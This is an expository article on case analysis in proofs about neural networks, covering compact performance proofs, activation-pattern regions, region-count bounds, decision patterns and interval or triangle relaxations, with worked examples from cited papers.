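# Case analysis in proofs about neural networks, and how few cases such a proof can need

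## What a proof about a neural network is, and what counts as a case

A proof about a neural network establishes a property of one particular trained network, such as that it gives the right answer on at least 95% of all possible inputs, or that no input within some range can make its output exceed a limit. Such proofs belong to formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. Most of them rely on case analysis, which divides the possibilities into cases that together cover all of them and proves the statement for each case. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem worked this way, with a computer checking the cases.

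If a network has finitely many possible inputs, we can always put each input in its own group and run the network on every one. This is conclusive, but it takes too much computation for anything larger than a toy network. A usable proof has to handle many inputs at a time, but the larger a group is, the harder it is to find something useful that holds for every member.

### The parts of a network

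A network takes a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, using coefficients called weights, and adds constants called biases. In many networks, each neuron in the layer then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without this step, the whole network would be a single affine function, meaning weighted sums plus constants, and proofs would be easy. The weights and biases are set during training, and a proof treats them as fixed numbers.

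Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, use a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. One neuron computes a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), two more compute ReLU(−2a) and ReLU(a), and the output is ReLU(−2a) + 2·ReLU(a). On the input (2, 1), a is 1, the next two neurons give 0 and 1, and the output is 2. When both inputs lie between 1 and 2, the output can never be −1 or lower, because it is a sum of non-negative numbers with positive coefficients. This argument is a complete proof, and it covers infinitely many inputs without dividing them into groups.

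Language models use an arrangement called a transformer. As *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) explains, a transformer works on a sequence of vectors and not on raw text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and assigns each token a vector. An attention layer then moves information between positions. At a given position it computes a score for every token it can read, and the softmax function turns the scores s₁, …, sₖ into weights

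e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₖ)),

which are positive and add up to 1. The output of attention is the average, under those weights, of vectors computed from the tokens. At the end the network produces one number per vocabulary entry, the logit of that token, and its prediction is the token with the largest logit. Proofs about attention lean on an elementary fact: whatever the weights, a weighted average lies between the smallest and the largest of the numbers averaged.

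### The theorem template

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a general form for theorems about how well a network performs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer a network's weights into an algorithm that a person can follow. Write M for the network, t for an input, l for the correct answer, D for a probability distribution over such pairs, and f for a scoring rule. The theorem states that the expected score is at least some number b:

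E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b, with (l, t) drawn from D.

If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is the accuracy. The number b is the bound. A bound close to the true score is tight, and one that carries no information, such as an accuracy of at least 0%, is vacuous.

The proof uses a program C and a mathematical argument Q. C takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q, which is written once, shows that for every network M′ of the given architecture, C(M′) is at most the true expected score of M′. Running C on the network of interest gives the lower bound b. The proof consists of Q and the record of that run.

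Q covers all possible weights, so it does not assume that anyone has understood the network correctly. If the design of C rests on a mistaken idea of how the network works, C returns a low number, which is a looser bound but still a valid one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe the same construction as a verifier program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. They value it as a test for explanations from any source.

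Gross and colleagues wrote C in ordinary numerical code and Q on paper, though both could be written in a proof assistant (software that checks every logical step). Q concerns real numbers, but C runs in a computer's rounded arithmetic, so a fully rigorous proof would also have to bound the difference. They expect existing methods to be able to do this and leave it to future work.

Proof length means the computation needed to check the proof. The weights of a network take up far more room than any reasonable Q, so the length is roughly the computation needed to run C. Gross and colleagues measure it by how the running time grows with the size of the network and its inputs, and by counting floating-point operations. They measure tightness as the ratio of b to the true score. A compact proof takes much less computation to check than running the network on every input, and still gives a useful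 bound.

### Cases and how to combine them

A case is a set of inputs that one step of a proof handles together, with one bound valid for all of them. Formally, cover the possible inputs with sets S₁, …, Sₘ. For each Sᵢ, find a number bᵢ such that the score f(l, M(t)) is at least bᵢ for every input t in Sᵢ. If the sets do not overlap, then

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ P(S₁)·b₁ + … + P(Sₘ)·bₘ,

where P(Sᵢ) is the probability that an input falls in Sᵢ. The reason is short. The overall average is the probability-weighted sum of the averages within the sets, and the average within a set cannot be lower than the worst value in it. If some sets do overlap, assign each shared input to just one of them and the formula applies to the trimmed sets.

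When the score is accuracy, bᵢ is 1 if the proof shows that the network is right on every member of Sᵢ, and 0 otherwise. Even if Sᵢ has a million members, a single one makes bᵢ 0 if the network gets it wrong, or if the network gets it right but the argument is too crude to show it.

The hard part is finding bᵢ without running the network on every member of Sᵢ. Gross and colleagues first use a relaxation, a simpler and looser description of the computation that still contains every true value. Within it they pick a few extreme inputs and prove, as part of Q, that nothing else in the set can score lower. C then has to evaluate only those extreme inputs.

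A small example shows the whole procedure. Let x and y be whole numbers from 0 to 63, and consider the network that computes

max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x).

Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, uses this identity as a building block for networks that find the largest of six numbers. With two numbers there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 inputs, and two cases suffice:

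- If y ≤ x, then y − x is not positive, the ReLU gives 0, and the output is x, which is the maximum.
- If y > x, the ReLU gives y − x, and the output is x + (y − x) = y, which is the maximum.

The case y ≤ x contains 2,080 inputs and the case y > x contains 2,016. If x and y could each take a million values, running every input would take a trillion runs, but the same two cases would still be enough. The cases meet where the ReLU neuron switches between off and on. Many verifiers of ReLU networks systematically divide inputs this way.

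Training seldom lands on weights this clean. Suppose the network computes x + 0.99·ReLU(y − x), and count an output as right when it lies less than half a unit from the true maximum. If y ≤ x the output is still exact. If y > x it falls short by 0.01·(y − x), which is harmless up to a difference of 49 and too much from 50 onwards. Only 105 of the 4,096 inputs have a difference that large, but all 105 sit in the case y > x, so the two-case proof loses that case entirely. Splitting it at a difference of 50 repairs the damage:

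| Cases | Bound, all pairs equally likely | Bound, only pairs with y > x, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all inputs together) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 (y ≤ x; y > x) | 50.8% | 0% |
| 3 (y ≤ x; difference 1 to 49; difference 50 or more) | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 4,096 (every input separately) | 97.4% | 94.8% |

Three well-chosen cases do as well as 4,096. Knowing where to put the third one took some knowledge of how the network errs.

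The table's last column also shows that the same cases can be used for another input distribution. The numbers bᵢ do not depend on how likely the inputs are, so a new distribution changes only the weights P(Sᵢ) in the final sum and requires no new analysis of the network. Gross and colleagues separate these steps in their programs, where one function bounds the score on a restricted collection of inputs and a much simpler one combines the results.

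Claims about the worst case need even less, because they use only the worst bᵢ and ignore the probabilities. If the score is the size of the error, the two cases of the 0.99 network prove that its output is never more than 0.63 from the true maximum, since the shortfall is largest at x = 0 and y = 63. Reweighting always gives a valid bound, but the bound may be poor. Whoever chose the cases worked hardest on the inputs that the original distribution made likely, and the new distribution may concentrate on inputs that the old cases treated roughly. For this reason, the bound from the two-case proof above falls from 50.8% to 0%.

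### Two extreme proofs and the line between them

At one extreme, the brute-force proof runs the network on every input, so each input is its own case. Its bound equals the true score by definition, so the formal proof that the method works, in the paper by Gross and colleagues, is a single line. At the other extreme, a proof doesn't use any information about the network. Accuracy is at least 0% whatever the weights are, so one case covers everything and the proof has practically zero length, but the bound is vacuous.

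Running the network on n of N equally likely inputs, all of which it gets right, proves that its accuracy is at least n/N, so the bound rises in a straight line with the number of runs. This proof has n cases of one input each and one case for all the remaining inputs, with a bound of 0. Running the network on half the inputs proves a bound of at most 50%. Jason Gross, who led the work on compact proofs, told Daniel Filan in the 2025 interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that one can follow the line up to the true accuracy by choosing inputs the network gets right, after which further runs add nothing. He treats the line as the baseline for proofs that use no understanding of the network. A proof that gets a better bound from the same amount of computation must have exploited some regularity in the network.

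A brute-force proof, which runs the model on every input, quickly becomes infeasible as the inputs get longer. One of the transformers that Gross and colleagues trained picks the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. It has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and running them all takes about a minute. Each additional number multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64. For twenty numbers, they estimate that a brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ floating-point operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

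It is not yet known whether understanding can beat the line for large networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-authored and which continues this work, obtains non-vacuous bounds for single layers of a small language model but not for the whole model.

### Number of cases, cost per case, proof length

The number of cases in a proof does not determine its length, which is the total computation for the individual cases plus any computation they share. Someone could treat all 4,096 inputs of the maximum network as one case and then bound that case by running the network on every input. This proof would have only one case but would be as long as brute force. Conversely, many cases can take little computation if they all use the same table of precomputed results.

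Isac and colleagues' verifier proves that no input to a network violates a given property, and it records the proof as a tree. Each branching point splits the inputs by whether some ReLU neuron is on or off, and each leaf is a case with its own short certificate. The verifier also stores many intermediate facts about how large or small particular neurons' values can get. Isac and colleagues removed the facts that no certificate needed. They kept every leaf, because the proof must cover every case, but the average proof size still fell by 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark, and the time to check the proofs fell by 30% to 88%.

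Gross instead starts with the length of the proof and works out the cases from it. He told Filan that he first fixes a budget, such as a running time that grows with the square of the vocabulary size, and then asks which ways of dividing the inputs into cases fit within it.

### Finding a proof and checking it

Proof length does not include the effort of finding the proof, whether that was months spent studying the network or a long computer search whose result is quick to verify. Gross and colleagues apply this rule even to single operations. When C needs a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple components, they count only the work of verifying that the components are valid and multiply back to the original matrix.

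Finding an identity can take much more work than proving it. Myrisiotis used a computer search to find an identity that expresses the maximum of six numbers with 39 absolute-value terms. Its proof fits on paper. The proof uses a few three-way case splits, each based on which of three neighbouring numbers is the largest, rather than going through all 720 possible orderings of the six numbers.

There is also a practical reason for the separation. Verifiers are complicated programs, and Isac and colleagues point out that bugs or rounding errors can lead them to wrong conclusions. If a small, trusted checker goes through the finished proof, nobody has to trust the verifier. A proof needs a tree of cases only to show that no counterexample exists. When a property fails, a single counterexample is enough, and anybody can check it by running it through the network.

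### One input's surroundings or all inputs

Much of the verification literature proves local robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the standard definition: for a given input x and radius ε, the network classifies every x₀ with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε the same way as x. This small ball around x contains infinitely many points, so a proof cannot run them one by one. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) notes, local robustness leaves the rest of the input space unconstrained.

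The same consistency cannot be required around every input, because any classifier that uses more than one class has a boundary, and two inputs just either side of it are close together but get different answers. One remedy is to require consistency only for inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. The theorem template of Gross and colleagues is global in another sense, because it bounds the average score over the whole input distribution, without requiring neighbouring inputs to get the same answer. A local proof may divide its ball into cases, but a global proof needs cases that cover all inputs, so the number of cases matters far more.

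### Why prove anything

For many purposes, a random sample of inputs gives a good estimate of accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation a proof needs, and statistical guarantees can sometimes replace proof. But samples can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a network fails on one request in a million. A test on 10,000 random requests has a 99% chance of finding no failures, while a billion requests in use would produce about a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a language model can look safe in a small test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

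A proof covers inputs that nobody thought to try, but it helps only if it proves the right thing. Filan objected to Gross that a network with a guaranteed accuracy of 99.99% could still fail disastrously on the remaining 0.01%. Gross answered with the reweighting described above, keeping the cases but either putting heavy weight on the dangerous ones or using the worst bound among them. He conceded that the bounds might then be much worse.

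Filan asked whether this flexibility was specific to the maximum-finding task. Gross thought it was general, because "the first thing you do in a proof is you do case analysis". He found the same pattern in otherwise dissimilar methods, including those that push intervals of numbers through a network and those that treat each learned feature as something like a case. Filan then suggested that case analysis might help because a network does not process every input in a completely different way, so a proof can have far fewer cases than there are inputs. Gross agreed, and added that if networks generalise, and if short proofs about them exist, it is because networks do not treat each input specially.

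Gross offered his remark as an observation from his own projects and said he did not know the deepest reason for it. Filan's suggestion contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first, that networks share processing across inputs, is hard to doubt for any network that performs well on inputs it was not trained on. The second, that a proof can use this sharing, does not follow from the first. A network might process a million inputs in nearly the same way, and there might still be no way to prove that the small differences never matter without a lot of computation.

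## Cases set by the on and off states of neurons

The two cases of the maximum network correspond to the off and on states of its one ReLU neuron. Neuron states can define the cases for a ReLU network of any size. A neuron is on for a given input if its output is positive and off if its output is zero. The list of all the neurons' states is the input's activation pattern. An on neuron outputs its weighted sum unchanged and an off neuron contributes nothing, so the network is a single affine function on all inputs with the same pattern.

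The inputs with a given pattern also form a convex set with flat sides, at most one per neuron. Each state of a first-layer neuron corresponds to a linear inequality in the inputs. Once the first layer's states are fixed, the sums in the second layer are affine functions of the inputs, so the second layer's states give more linear inequalities, and so on up the network. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that these sets are convex with flat sides for every network with piecewise linear activation functions, though functions other than ReLU may give two sides per neuron.

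Linear programming can check a linear claim about such a set exactly, without a relaxation. It is a standard method for finding the smallest value of a linear function under linear inequalities. To prove that class 1 outscores class 2, one minimises the class 1 score minus the class 2 score over the set. If the minimum is positive, the claim holds for every input in the set, and if it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

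### Six regions in a small network

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate their method on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and a score for each of two classes:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)

y₁ = c − d, y₂ = d − c

Suppose that a, b and c are on and d is off. Then c = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2(x₁ + x₂), and the network is the affine map

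y₁ = 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂, y₂ = −0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂.

The pattern holds where x₁ − x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 0, 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ > 0 and −0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ ≤ 0. The third inequality is the same as y₁ > 0, so class 1 wins on the whole region.

Four neurons allow 16 patterns, but most of them contradict themselves. For example, c and d are never on together, because c needs 0.5a to be more than 0.2b and d needs it to be less than 0.1b. Working through the rest leaves six:

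| Neurons that are on | Region | y₁ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | x₁ > 0 and −x₁ < x₂ < (3/7)x₁ | 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ | class 1 |
| a, b | x₁ > 0 and (3/7)x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ (2/3)x₁ | 0 | tie |
| a, b, d | x₁ > 0 and (2/3)x₁ < x₂ < x₁ | 0.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ | class 2 |
| a, c | x₂ < x₁ and x₂ ≤ −x₁ | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | class 1 |
| b, d | x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₂ > −x₁ | −0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ | class 2 |
| none | x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ −x₁ | 0 | tie |

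These six cases describe the network on the entire plane.

Two of the regions have the same affine function, y₁ = 0, so this network has five or six linear regions, depending on the definition. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use that do not agree, and traced small errors in earlier papers to the confusion. One of their examples has seven regions if every activation pattern counts, and three if only distinct affine functions do. A proof that treats each activation pattern as a separate case has to cover all seven.

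### The most regions a network can have

With n neurons there are at most 2ⁿ patterns, since each neuron has two states. A single layer usually allows far fewer. Each neuron's boundary is then a hyperplane, which for two inputs is a straight line. The first line cuts the plane into two regions. The second crosses the first and cuts both of them, which adds two more. In general the k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, which divide it into k pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. Ten neurons on two inputs therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions, not 1,024. For d inputs the maximum is

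C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this formula from the geometry of hyperplanes.

When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum is exactly 2ⁿ, so the number of cases is no longer reduced. For example, a layer of 100 neurons whose input is a 784-pixel image can have 2¹⁰⁰ regions.

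Extra layers can raise the count in another way. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, starts from the function

f(x) = ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)).

As x goes from 0 to ½, f rises from 0 to 1, and as x goes on to 1, f falls back to 0. When f is applied to its own output, the inner f covers the whole interval once on the way up and once on the way down. The outer f traces a full triangle each time, so the graph has two peaks and four straight pieces. With k copies in a row, 3k neurons give 2ᵏ pieces. Ten copies use 30 neurons and give 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, while a single layer of 30 neurons on one input has at most 31 on the entire line. This is because adding a function with p straight pieces to one with q gives at most p + q pieces, while feeding one into the other can give p·q.

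Montúfar and colleagues extend the folding to more inputs. The map from (x₁, x₂) to (|x₁|, |x₂|) lays the four quadrants of the plane on top of each other, so any pattern that later layers produce in one quadrant appears in all four. They construct networks in which every layer except the last folds each coordinate several times. With two inputs and three layers of ten neurons, each of the first two layers multiplies the number of regions by 5² = 25 and the last multiplies it by 56, for a total of 35,000. A single layer of 30 neurons gives at most 466.

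A proof can have few cases even when the function has many regions. For example, composing a thousand copies of Telgarsky's f gives a function with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pieces, but one case is enough to prove that its output lies between 0 and 1. Every output of f lies in that range, so the output of the last copy does too.

Folding also needs suitable weights. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) points out that if we scale the triangle f down to a height a of at most ½, its output never reaches past the fold. Composing k copies then gives a(2a)ᵏ⁻¹·f, a lower triangle with no new peaks. Montúfar and colleagues note that small changes to the weights of a folded network do not destroy its regions, so such networks occupy a nonzero volume of weight space, though it may be very small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that Telgarsky's theorem does not prove that training will find them.

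### How many regions real networks have

Training seems to find nothing of the kind. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bound the average number of regions of a network with random weights. For N neurons and d inputs, with N at least d, the average number per unit volume of input space is at most

(T·N)ᵈ / d!,

where T is a constant that depends on how steep the neurons' functions are and how their biases are spread. Depth does not appear in the formula. The reason is easiest to see with one input. A new region begins wherever some neuron's weighted sum crosses the level at which the neuron switches. For one neuron to create many regions, its sum has to swing back and forth across that level many times, which takes either very steep slopes or very well-coordinated weights. Ordinary random weights have neither.

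The theorem covers training only if T stays bounded, which nobody had proved, so Hanin and Rolnick counted regions during training. They added neurons one at a time and checked which existing regions each new neuron cut. They counted only along lines and in planes, where this method takes a manageable amount of computation. For networks training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the number of regions in a plane through input space started near N²/2, dipped slightly and recovered. They then tried to increase the count by training networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. For 96 neurons, N²/2 is 4,608. The count started near that number and never exceeded a small multiple of it at any learning rate they tried. A construction by Montúfar and colleagues shows that the same architecture can have more than 34 million regions.

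Although the regions are few compared with what depth could produce, there are often still far too many for a proof to check one at a time. The counts are for lines and planes, but an MNIST image has 784 dimensions. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's own bound becomes 2ᴺ, so the theorem rules out nothing for a 96-neuron network on full images. Even with few inputs, Nᵈ/d! gets large, reaching about 3 × 10²³ for 1,000 neurons and ten inputs.

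Papers from 2026 mostly agree that the maximum is a poor guide. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) summarises earlier measurements in which trained networks did not reach the theoretical bounds and many of their regions had nearly the same affine function as their neighbours. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) counts only the patterns that data points occupy. In its experiments with one hidden layer, the number after training could be well below what Hanin and Rolnick's work would predict. This number is more relevant for a proof about a fixed dataset, which can ignore regions that contain no data points, but a claim about all possible inputs must cover those regions too. A count also does not distinguish a huge region from a sliver, so *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) also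 describes regions by their volume, elongation and number of boundaries.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six definitions. (#P is the class of problems that ask for the number of solutions, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for its hardest members.) With one hidden layer, one can quickly test whether the function bends anywhere by grouping the neurons that share a hyperplane and checking whether their bends cancel. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether the function bends is NP-hard, and under common assumptions no fast algorithm can estimate the number of regions to within an exponential factor. A proof can do without this number as long as its cases cover every possibility, and verifiers that use branch and bound split on a neuron's state only where they have to.

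### Fixing only some of the neurons

In the six-region network, the state of neuron c is enough to determine when class 1 wins. If c is on, then 0.5a > 0.2b, so d must be off, and y₁ = c is positive while y₂ is negative. This argument doesn't need separate cases for the states of a and b, so it covers two of the six regions.

Gopinath and colleagues use the term decision pattern for a condition that fixes the states of some neurons and leaves the others free. They look for patterns that guarantee a particular output. If a pattern includes every neuron that feeds into the neurons it fixes, the matching inputs still form one convex set. A pattern that fixes only neurons in a middle layer covers a union of many convex sets, and this union may have an irregular shape. In a toy network from *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), a pattern that fixes one neuron out of four covers five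 linear regions.

One way to find a pattern is to start with the complete pattern of a single input and stop fixing the states of neurons, beginning with the last layer, for as long as a verifier can still prove the output. Another is to record neuron states for many inputs and train a decision tree to predict the output from them. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern, which the verifier then checks. *Prophecy* (2025) presents a tool that uses the decision-tree method.

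Gopinath and colleagues mainly tested one of the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and takes five numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Hanin and Rolnick's rule of thumb, N⁵/5!, would give such a network about 20 billion regions. Of the 384,221 sample inputs, 109,417 (28%) matched a single pattern in the fifth layer, for the advice "clear of conflict". The verifier could not prove the pattern as learned, but within five minutes it proved a stricter version, which may cover fewer inputs. One later proof required them to fix the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

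They also tried fixing every neuron up to the fifth layer, which produced 3,600 different patterns for 5,532 of the same inputs. The verifier proved every case in about a minute each, but a case covered only one and a half inputs on average, which is hardly better than running the network on every input. In an MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons, a pattern that fixed all 100 neurons matched one training image out of 60,000. Another pattern fixed six neurons in the seventh layer and matched 5,145 images, all of which the network classified as a 6.

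Late layers give the broadest cases, but a proof about average performance also needs the probability of each case. The direct way to check whether an input matches a fifth-layer pattern is to run the first five layers on it, which in a six-layer network is most of the computation of running the whole network. Gopinath and colleagues met the same limit when they used patterns as a shortcut, stopping the computation as soon as an image matched one. On a larger MNIST network, this cut running time by 22%, but accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03% because they had tested these patterns without proving them.

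Worst-case claims avoid the problem because they need no probabilities. To show that every input in a set A leads to output B, it is enough to show that A implies the pattern and that the pattern implies B. Each half concerns only part of the network. For one safety property of ACAS Xu, splitting the proof this way cut the time from 31 minutes to 7. For another, a direct attempt ran out of time after 12 hours. No single pattern covered all of A there, so the second proof used many patterns, with the leftover inputs split up and the pieces run in parallel. The longest piece took 2 hours and 10 minutes. Elapsed time on parallel machines doesn't measure total computation, so it is unclear how much shorter the second proof was.

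Patterns can also replace the small balls used in local robustness. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) proposes verifying that every input with a certain pattern gets the same class. It also proposes combining a pattern with a ball, so that the proof can skip unnatural inputs inside the ball.

### The polytope lens

Partial patterns merge regions that share some neuron states. Another way is to merge regions that lie close together. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) propose regions, which they call polytopes, as the basic units for explaining what a network has learned. Each polytope gets a code with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Two polytopes that share a side normally differ in one digit, so their affine functions are similar unless the neuron for that digit has unusually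 large weights. On this view, a group of nearby polytopes represents a concept.

They tested the idea on an image classifier, InceptionV1, and a small language model, GPT2-small. Clustering the codes alone, without the sizes of the activations, still grouped inputs with similar meanings. In the image classifier, polytope boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but grew towards the output, and it was absent in an untrained network. A third prediction, that the classifier's answer would change where boundaries are dense, held only in part, because scaling activations up often changed the answer where boundaries were sparse.

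If this picture is right, trained networks have natural cases that are much larger than single regions, which fits the finding that neighbouring regions often have nearly the same affine function. To treat a group of such regions as one case, a proof has to bound the most that the differing neurons could add for any input in the group, not just show that the regions are similar on average. This is easy for one neuron, because its effect is zero at the boundary where it switches on and grows steadily with distance from that boundary. With hundreds of differing neurons, the sum of their separate worst cases may exceed the margin between the right answer's score and the next highest. Black and colleagues did not attempt proofs and were unsure whether the approach would be worth the effort even for interpretation.

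### Real numbers and tokens

Division by neuron states is most useful when inputs are real numbers. Checking every input is impossible because there are infinitely many, but there are only finitely many patterns of neuron states, so a complete list of regions is finite. The method can be practical for a small network with few inputs, as in ACAS Xu.

A language model has finitely many inputs of a given length. For example, there are 16.8 million sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of 64. A layer of 30 ReLU neurons has about a billion possible patterns, so each of those inputs could have its own. Each input would then be alone in its region, and solving a linear program for that region would take more computation than running the network once, so the proof would be longer than brute force. Hanin and Rolnick's counts don't show how often this happens, because they counted regions along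 lines and planes, while token sequences are isolated points in a high-dimensional space.

Most language models also contain functions with no straight pieces. GELU, a common replacement for ReLU, multiplies t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Its graph approaches a straight line far from zero on either side, but it is not exactly affine on any interval. GPT2-small uses GELU, so the codes that Black and colleagues computed for it record which side of a threshold each neuron is on, but they do not mark out regions where the model is affine. Softmax is also curved, and attention multiplies the softmax weights by vectors that depend on the input too. Black and colleagues left open how to extend polytopes to attention.

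Gross told Filan that the nonlinear parts of a network seem to be the hardest to compress into a short proof. The transformer that Gross and his colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers uses only attention, so it has no ReLU neurons whose on and off states could define cases. A proof about this transformer can still divide the inputs into cases, but within each case it has to bound a curved function instead of solving a linear one exactly.

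## Cases set by interval propagation and branch and bound

A proof can bound the network's outputs in each case instead of solving the case exactly. Interval propagation takes a box of inputs, meaning a range for each input number, and computes a range for each neuron in turn. The final ranges contain every output the network can produce on the box. The box can then serve as one case, however many linear regions it overlaps. The method works for curved activation functions as well as for ReLU.

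### Passing a box through the layers

Describe each range by its centre and its radius, which is half its width. A box then has a vector of centres m and a vector of radii r. An affine layer with weights W and biases b turns it into a box with

centre Wm + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The absolute values allow for every input being off in whichever direction does the most harm. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so it turns a range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put the cost of the whole calculation at about two runs of the network.

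When both inputs to the small network of Isac and colleagues lie between 1 and 2, each has centre 1.5 and radius 0.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 0 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it lies in [−1, 1], and a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies in [0, 1]. The next two neurons receive −2a, which lies in [−2, 0], and a itself. The output, ReLU(−2a) + 2·ReLU(a), therefore lies in [0, 2]. This range is exact, since the input (1, 1) gives 0 and the input (2, 1) gives 2.

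The ranges also show which neurons can switch within the box. Since −2a is never positive, the neuron that receives it always outputs zero. Since a is never negative, the neuron that receives it always passes it on unchanged. Neurons like these are stable, and a proof can replace each one exactly, with either zero or its weighted sum. The neuron that receives x₁ − x₂ is unstable, because its input can have either sign. A neuron is unstable when the radius of its input range is larger than the distance from the range's centre to zero. Stable neurons don't switch within the box, so a proof never has to split on them, and a box with k unstable neurons has at most 2ᵏ activation patterns, however large the network is.

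### Why the ranges come out too wide

Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Then y is the absolute value of x, so it lies between 0 and 1. Interval propagation gives x and −x the same range, [−1, 1], so it gives each ReLU the range [0, 1] and their sum the range [0, 2]. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The calculation can't exclude this, because it keeps only a range for each neuron and doesn't record that both terms depend on the same x.

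Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5. One case is not enough, but two are if we split the inputs at x = 0. For x in [0, 1], the first term lies in [0, 1] and the second is zero, so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], the first term is zero and the second lies in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1].

The split worked because it made both neurons stable and one of them zero. Stability alone is not always enough. Consider

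h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to ½ as x goes from 0 to ½ and then stays level. For x in [½, 1] both neurons are on and h is exactly ½. But the two terms have the ranges [½, 1] and [0, ½], so the intervals allow h to be as large as 1. Smaller boxes help, because on a box of width w in this stretch the bound is ½ + w. If we prove h ≤ 0.6 on [−1, 1] by repeatedly halving boxes, we need ten cases: [−1, 0], [0, ½], and eight pieces of width 1/16.

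In a deep network the error accumulates, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Gowal and colleagues remove some of this error at the last layer by bounding the difference between two classes' scores directly, as a single weighted sum of the last hidden layer, instead of computing a range for each score and comparing the ranges. Whatever the two scores have in common then cancels.

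### Relaxations that keep track of the input

The triangle relaxation keeps more of this information. For an unstable neuron with input t in [l, u] and output z, it uses three inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, z ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of z against t, they enclose the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the bent line of the ReLU. Replacing every unstable neuron with its triangle turns the network into a list of linear inequalities, and linear programming finds the largest output they allow. The verifier Planet works this way. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) compares it with Reluplex, another early verifier, which is looser because it uses the flat limit z ≤ u instead of the triangle's sloping upper side.

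For y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the sloping sides give ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add them, x cancels and y ≤ 1. This bound is exact and needs only one case, where intervals needed two. For h the triangle gives at most ¾, which is better than 1 but too weak to prove h ≤ 0.6. Splitting at x = 0 gives a proof with two cases. In the left half, both neurons are off. In the right half, the first neuron outputs exactly x, so h ≤ x − max(0, x − ½) ≤ ½.

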